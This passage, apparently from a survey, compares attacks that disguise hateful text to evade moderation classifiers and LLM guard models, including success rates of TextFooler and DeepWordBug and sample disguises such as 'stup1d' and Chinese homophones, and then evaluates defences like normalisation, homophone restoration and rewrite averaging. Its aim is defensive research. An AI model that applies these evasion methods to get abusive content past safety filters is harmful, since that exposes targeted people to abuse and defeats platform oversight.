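| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 79 | 76 | 99 |
| BAE | Words suggested by a language model | 61 | 61 | 71 |
| Pruthi | Misspellings | 35 | 40 | 67 |
| PSO | Words with related meanings | 31 | 35 | 62 |

Here DeepWordBug almost matched TextFooler, and beat it by a point on Civil Comments. Two methods that misspell words differed by 32 to 44 points, and two that replace words differed by 36 to 51. The program that chose a change is therefore a better guide to its effect than the fact that the change is at the word level. The software also matters, since two versions of TextBugger from different libraries succeeded on 65% and 74% of the Wikipedia comments.

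The equal cap on queries may have helped DeepWordBug catch up, because the word methods had made more use of extra attempts in HateBench. But TextFooler averaged well below 500 queries there, so a cap of 500 would have stopped only its longest searches. The classifiers and comments also differed, and Asthana and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

They also paid five people to rate each of 5,581 altered texts. About 81% of the altered abusive comments still counted as toxic, but only about half of the altered reviews and tweets in their sentiment datasets kept the original label. Most of the altered comments in *TaeBench* also stayed toxic, but neither study measured whether a comment still attacked the same group. A text can therefore pass their test and fail the one in HateBench, as the sentence about chess tournaments would.

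### What readers notice

People may also reject an altered text because it reads strangely. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Nine word-level methods, including TextFooler and PWWS, had altered some of the reviews to mislead a sentiment classifier. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, unlabelled and in random order.

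| | Unaltered | All altered | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the original label | 88.8% | 71.9% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered it | 21.4% | 60.3% | 61.5% | 65.5% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that participants would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. But participants also disagreed with the original label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of that. Two of the nine methods did far worse than the rest. Only 55% of their reviews kept the original label, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones.

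Participants suspected that a computer had changed most of the reviews that TextFooler had altered, even though they usually understood them as intended. On average, they rated the clarity of altered reviews 2.6 out of 4, compared with 3.4 for unaltered ones. They suspected 87% of the altered reviews whose meaning they found unclear, but only 26% of those they found very clear. They were less suspicious of altered reviews in which they saw grammatical errors, perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes.

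The questionnaire probably made people more suspicious than they would be on social media, because it opened with a note that a program might have replaced some of the words. Results also depend on what annotators are asked. When Zhu and colleagues asked annotators whether a person could plausibly have written each toxic comment, allowing for informal internet language, the annotators accepted about 80% of the raw altered texts. Those texts included misspellings as well as synonyms, and abusive comments are often badly written to begin with.

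An odd style protects readers less from hate speech than from fraudulent email. An email that seems machine-garbled may fail to deceive anyone, but a clumsy insult can still hurt the person who reads it. The suspicion raised by an odd style helps mainly when a moderator sees the text before its target does.

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level methods because people notice misspellings easily and a spelling corrector can often undo them. This suggests a trade-off between character-level and word-level changes, since a misspelling is easier to notice but leaves the intended word recoverable, while a synonym may change what the sentence says or whom it is about.

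### Why fixed and optimised results do not fit in one ranking

Models lost 24% of their correct decisions to SinoGlyphBench's fixed changes, and DeepWordBug's success rate was about three times that figure. This doesn't mean that English misspellings do three times as much damage as altered Chinese characters.

Search effort alone can produce a difference of that size. Shen and colleagues also ran TextFooler against models they had trained to imitate each detector, then tried each resulting text once on the real detector. The original texts, the method and the real detectors were the same as before.

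| | Perspective | OpenAI | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search against the detector itself | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Search against a stand-in | 38–47% | 25–33% | 21–50% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on feedback from the detector it attacked. The lower figures also come from a search, so they may be higher than a fixed rule would achieve.

The choice of detector matters just as much. Zhu and colleagues tested four detectors on the same comments, which programs had altered to fool other classifiers. OpenAI's service missed 22% of the comments from one source and 36% from another. An early version of Llama Guard missed 77% and 67%. A system based on GPT-3.5 missed only 9% and 7%, but it also flagged 60% and 50% of harmless comments that programs had altered to look toxic. Its low miss rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to flag unusual text. HateBench's attack experiments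 included no harmless texts, so they cannot show whether detectors that withstand the attacks also flag harmless text too often.

The languages and the starting texts differ as well. HateBench started with hateful texts that three detectors had all recognised, whereas the models tested on SinoGlyphBench misjudged about half of its texts before any alteration. Even within HateBench, results from two samples differed by several points.

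Evidence on recent prompted models is also hard to fit into a ranking of levels. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) reported that seven large models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed an average of 38% of harmful Chinese posts as submitted and 80% after repeated rewriting. All the posts had already escaped a platform's moderation, so the 38% figure is higher than it would be for ordinary harmful posts. The rewriting also combined several kinds of change, so the 42-point rise cannot be divided among character, word and sentence changes. To rank the levels for current models, researchers would have to repeat HateBench's design with prompted models as the targets, give every method the same number of queries, and have people check that the altered texts are still harmful.

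## Methods that restore detection

Before a detector reads a post, a platform can replace unusual characters with standard ones, restore disguised words or check whether someone has altered the text. It can also train the detector on altered texts and send doubtful posts to a human reviewer.

### Standardising characters

Unicode has several versions of many letters. Full-width Latin letters, for example, are as wide as a Chinese character and appear in East Asian text. People can easily read "ｉｄｉｏｔ", but each of its characters has a different Unicode number from the matching letter in "idiot". *Normalisation* converts such variants into one form.

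The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look the same, like a "Ç" stored as one character and a "Ç" stored as a "C" with a separate cedilla. Compatibility equivalent characters stand for the same letter or number but may look different, as full-width and ordinary letters do. The NFKC procedure removes both kinds of difference, turning "ｉｄｉｏｔ" into "idiot".

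NFKC does not change a Cyrillic "о" into the Latin "o", because they are separate letters that look alike. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes a table for matching such characters. A program separates letters from their accents, deletes invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with its entry in the table. If two strings produce the same result, they are *confusable*. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Because of those 31 characters, the result can depend on whether a program applies NFKC or the table first.

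Neither NFKC nor the table of confusables corrects misspellings made with ordinary keyboard characters. NFKC doesn't change basic English letters, digits or punctuation, so "stup1d" and "mo.ron" stay the same. The table of confusables treats the digit 1 as a lower-case L, which turns "stup1d" into "stupld".

Standardising can also damage legitimate writing. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary characters, so 2⁵ becomes 25, and the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Some languages need invisible characters. Deleting one changes "a letter" into "names of" in a Persian example, and spoils the appearance of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala. Applying the table of confusables to Russian would replace some Cyrillic letters with Latin ones and leave others unchanged, so a detector trained on Russian might no longer recognise ordinary words.

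A more cautious program would flag only words that mix scripts, such as "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", so it would not flag a Russian sentence that quotes an English word. But it would miss imitations written entirely in Cyrillic, which are possible for a few English words, such as "scope". The Unicode Consortium notes that a search for such imitations is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. It designed these checks for identifiers such as web addresses and does not intend the converted strings for display, so a platform that uses the checks on posts should leave the published text unchanged and convert only a copy for the detector.

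### Restoring Chinese sound-alikes

Normalisation cannot recover 垃圾 ("rubbish") from its common Chinese disguise 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), because both words use standard characters and are linked only by their similar sound. *Breaking the Cloak!* describes a way to reverse such substitutions with a homophone graph, a list of toxic words and a language model.

The homophone graph links characters that have the same pronunciation, ignoring tone, or that differ only in sounds speakers of some dialects confuse, such as "n" and "l". A program compares every short string in a post with every listed word of the same length. If each character in the string is linked to the character in the same position in the listed word, that word becomes a candidate. This finds most disguised words but also matches many innocent ones, such as 干净 ("clean"), which matches 杠精 ("troll").

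The language model then checks which candidates fit the sentence. If *X* is the post as written and *X′* is the post with one candidate inserted, the program calculates

> *D* = log *P*(*X*) − log *P*(*X′*)

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A negative *D* means that the toxic word fits better than what the user wrote. The program makes the replacement with the most negative *D*, recalculates the rest, and repeats this until no candidate improves the text. In a sentence about a clean kitchen, "troll" would be much less probable, so "clean" should stay.

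The researchers tested the method on 4,586 texts from ToxiCloakCN and 10,415 from COLDataset, another collection of Chinese posts. In the table, recall is the share of disguised characters that the program restored correctly. Precision falls as the program changes more undisguised characters.

| Texts and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN, matching only | 77.8% | 9.7% |
| ToxiCloakCN, with language model | 64.1% | 90.4% |
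| COLDataset, matching only | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| COLDataset, with language model | 87.7% | 99.7% |

The filter is essential on ToxiCloakCN, where matching alone changed far more harmless characters than disguised ones. On whole sentences from that dataset, the full method had an F1 score of 70.0. A general spelling corrector scored 41.3 and GPT-4o scored 16.0, although GPT-4o had only a short instruction and no list of toxic words. Three people checked 200 of the restored sentences and found no disguised text left in 89% of them. They were not asked whether the program had damaged harmless words.

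These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a real platform. Software had created the disguises by replacing words from a list. The restoration program used a cleaned version of the same list for ToxiCloakCN and the same search terms for COLDataset, so its vocabulary already included nearly every disguised word. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot identify new slang and does not cover emoji or split characters.

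In a test on look-alike characters, the method fully corrected about 95% of sentences, but its homophone graph had first been replaced with a graph of similarly shaped characters. This shows that the method can be adapted to another kind of disguise, but not that it can handle one its designers have not anticipated.

In one published failure, software had disguised 女生 ("girl") as 女省. The character 省 has two pronunciations, and the restoration program changed the word to 女性 ("woman"). The sentence argued that emotional neglect is equally wrong whether the victim is male or female, so it was not abusive even before the word was disguised. Restoration only makes the text more readable for the detector, and the experiments did not measure whether detectors then made better decisions.

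### Counting characters per token

Another approach is to look for signs of alteration without working out the original words. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) use the fact that tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into many short pieces. They divide the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens and flag the text if the result is too low.

In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits 613 characters of a speech by Martin Luther King into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a program shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage becomes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter would flag only the shifted version.

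Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: binary code, Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), shifted letters, reversed text, and digits or symbols in place of letters. With the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, their filter correctly classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the texts. However, they chose each threshold using all five encodings, so they did not test how the filter would handle an unfamiliar one.

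The filter's accuracy falls sharply when it has to distinguish encoded English from ordinary Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using GPT-2's older tokenizer to identify these languages first. That would prevent false alarms on ordinary Chinese, but they did not test whether the filter can find disguised Chinese.

Zychlinski and Kainan encoded whole prompts, whereas someone disguising an insult may change only one letter. Suppose the tokenizer splits "stup1d" into "stup", "1" and "d", and keeps every other word in "Chess players are stup1d people." whole. The sentence has 32 characters and 8 tokens, or 4.0 characters per token, which is well above the threshold. For texts that are only partly encoded, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time. They illustrate this with windows of five tokens but give no error rates for it. In the chess sentence, the five-token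 window with the lowest average still has 3.0 characters per token, so the filter would miss the misspelling. A shorter window would catch it but might also flag ordinary initials and dates.

### Testing how stable a text is

Counting characters can't reveal a synonym, because "dim" is as ordinary a token as "stupid". Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for a different sign, which is how strongly a model's representation of the text depends on single words. They rank the words by their influence on the decision, hide the top 20 one at a time, and measure how far the model's average hidden state moves:

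> *s* = 1 − cos(*e*, *e′*)

Here *e* is the average for the full text, *e′* is the average with one word hidden, and cos is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The mean was 0.028 for altered texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. A small neural network then learns to classify a text from the pattern of these values.

Tuck and Verma tested this on news articles and on reviews of films and businesses, not on harmful content. TextFooler, DeepWordBug or BERT-Attack had altered half of the texts. Accuracy averaged 88% over 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack. It was below 85% in five combinations, all with BERT-Attack.

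Tuck and Verma also tested the method on kinds of changes it had not been trained on, with mixed results. After training on TextFooler's synonyms, its F1 score was 0.904 on new texts with synonyms and 0.915 on DeepWordBug's misspellings. After training on misspellings, it scored 0.943 on misspellings but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word substitutions. If half of those test texts were altered, flagging every text as altered would have scored 0.667. Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to training on a weaker attack than the one used in the test.

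The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a platform could not apply it to a detector rented from another company. A platform that uses either filter still has to decide whether the post breaks its rules.

### Training on altered examples

In *adversarial training*, developers alter labelled texts, keep the original labels and train the detector on both versions. This worked well for Korean texts disguised by the same rules as the training examples. Chai and colleagues point out that it mostly helps against attacks seen in training. If an alteration removes the abuse but the label stays the same, the detector learns to flag harmless text.

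Chai and colleagues add a defence that does not depend on knowing the attack. A language model rewrites each incoming post several times, the detector scores the post and all the rewrites, and the average score decides:

> *p̄* = (*p*₀ + *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose a misspelled threat scores 0.30 and three rewrites in normal spelling score 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The average of the four scores is 0.675, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the post. A perturbation that hides the threat in one wording is unlikely to hide it in all of them.

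They tested this on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The table gives the success rates of four attack programs on the rumour dataset, each averaged over 20 repetitions. The last program combines changes at several levels.

| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
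| Language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| Average over rewrites | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Average over rewrites and five detectors | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

Adversarial training alone helped much less than having a language model clean or rewrite the text. With a single detector, averaging over several rewrites was only slightly better than cleaning the text once, and slightly worse against rephrasing. Using five detectors improved detection further.

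The method assumes that the rewrites keep the meaning. This may be easier with a rumour, which makes a factual claim, than with an insult, whose tone matters. If the rewrites soften an abusive post, as the paraphrases in HateBench often did, averaging will lower its score. Chai and colleagues' hate-speech dataset had only 100 test texts, so it is a weak check on this problem. They chose LLaMA, an open model, for the rewriting because many advanced models refuse to handle harmful text.

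The final system combines these ideas. It gives less weight to detectors and rewrites whose scores vary a lot. Training alternates between the detectors, which are trained on altered texts, and the part that sets the weights. After training on misspellings, synonyms and rephrasing, the system misclassified 10.6% of texts altered in those ways and 13.2% of texts altered by the program that combines levels, which was not used in training. Accuracy on that program's attack was 82.9%, compared with 79.3% without adversarial training.

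This is the best evidence here that a defence can cope with an unfamiliar attack on harmful content. The attack program was new to the system, but training had already covered attacks at the character, word and sentence levels. The defence also takes a lot of computation. With ten rewrites and five detectors, each post would need 55 scores in addition to the rewriting.

*Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, by Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues, also concludes that adversarial training can help. The researchers altered posts from Instagram, Twitter and Vine with synonyms or look-alike letters. Synonym attacks succeeded in 87% to 88% of cases against an older neural network, but in only 10% to 15% against CyberBERT, a version of BERT trained to recognise bullying. The paper's reported success rates are for models without adversarial training,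 so they do not show how much it helps or whether it works against new kinds of change.

A weak detector can also have a low attack success rate. Synonym substitutions reversed only 1% of one simple classifier's correct decisions on Instagram, but it had found only 31% of the bullying before the attack. CyberBERT found 73%, but it processes at most 30 tokens, and the average Instagram thread was about 590 words long. Changes beyond that limit could not affect its decision, so an attack had fewer useful words to alter. The limit mattered less on Twitter, where posts averaged 13 words, and CyberBERT still resisted most attacks there.

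Juarez and colleagues left out some tests with look-alike letters because every altered word became unknown to the model. They should have included these tests, since turning an insult into an unknown word is one way to hide it.

### False alarms and human review

As with coded language, the rarity of disguised abuse can make most of a filter's flags wrong. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 contain disguised harmful content. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces the following:

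| | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| All others | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,880 |

Only 4.3% of the filter's flags on the platform are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, about 98% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags on the platform to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than 0.09% of harmless posts.

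None of the methods above has shown such a low rate on a realistic mixture of posts. A filter that wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless posts would still produce 1,998 false alarms, about twice the number of harmful posts. Training can make the problem worse. After GPT-4o-mini learned from ten examples of disguised Chinese, it flagged 31% of harmless texts, a rate that would produce about 310,000 false alarms at this scale.

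If a moderator needed 30 seconds for each flagged post, checking 20,880 of them would take 174 hours. If a second detector kept 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, 855 harmful posts and 999 others would remain, and checking them would take about 15 hours. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. But a dialect spelling or an unusual name might mislead both, and the people who use them would bear most of the errors.

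*Breaking the Cloak!* says that a person should check everything its method flags. Platforms can also have moderators review posts with middling scores, or those that a guard model such as Qwen3Guard labels controversial. This should catch some optimised perturbations, because an attacker's search usually stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold. But moderators would never see a post whose disguise lowered the score much further, and an attacker who knew about the review queue could keep searching until they found such a disguise.

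### Defences at each level

There are more defences against character changes than against other perturbations. Normalisation and the table of confusables deal with variant and look-alike letters. The homophone graph handles Chinese sound-alikes, and the token filter handles text that is encoded throughout. Prompt warnings and image input help some models with altered Chinese characters. Ordinary spelling correction can undo many misspellings.

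The defences against word changes are adversarial training, the stability test and rewriting. There are even fewer against whole-sentence changes, mainly rewriting and training on paraphrases, which includes training a guard model to give paraphrases of the same text consistent scores. None of these defences supplies the unstated premise of an implicit attack, because a faithful rewrite leaves that premise unstated.

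Hardly any of these defences has been tested against an attacker who adapts to it. The studies of the homophone graph, the token filter and the stability test report no such trial. Chai and colleagues made their test suitably hard by assuming that attackers know how the detector works, but they used existing attack programs that were not designed to defeat the rewriting step. In the test with the unfamiliar program, every defended system received the same prepared set of altered texts rather than texts tailored to it.

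Tests that use texts prepared against a stand-in model can make a defence look much stronger than it is. HateBench found that such texts got past the real detectors far less often than texts found by searching against those detectors directly. OpenAI's newer moderation model was modestly more robust, but direct searches still usually succeeded against it.
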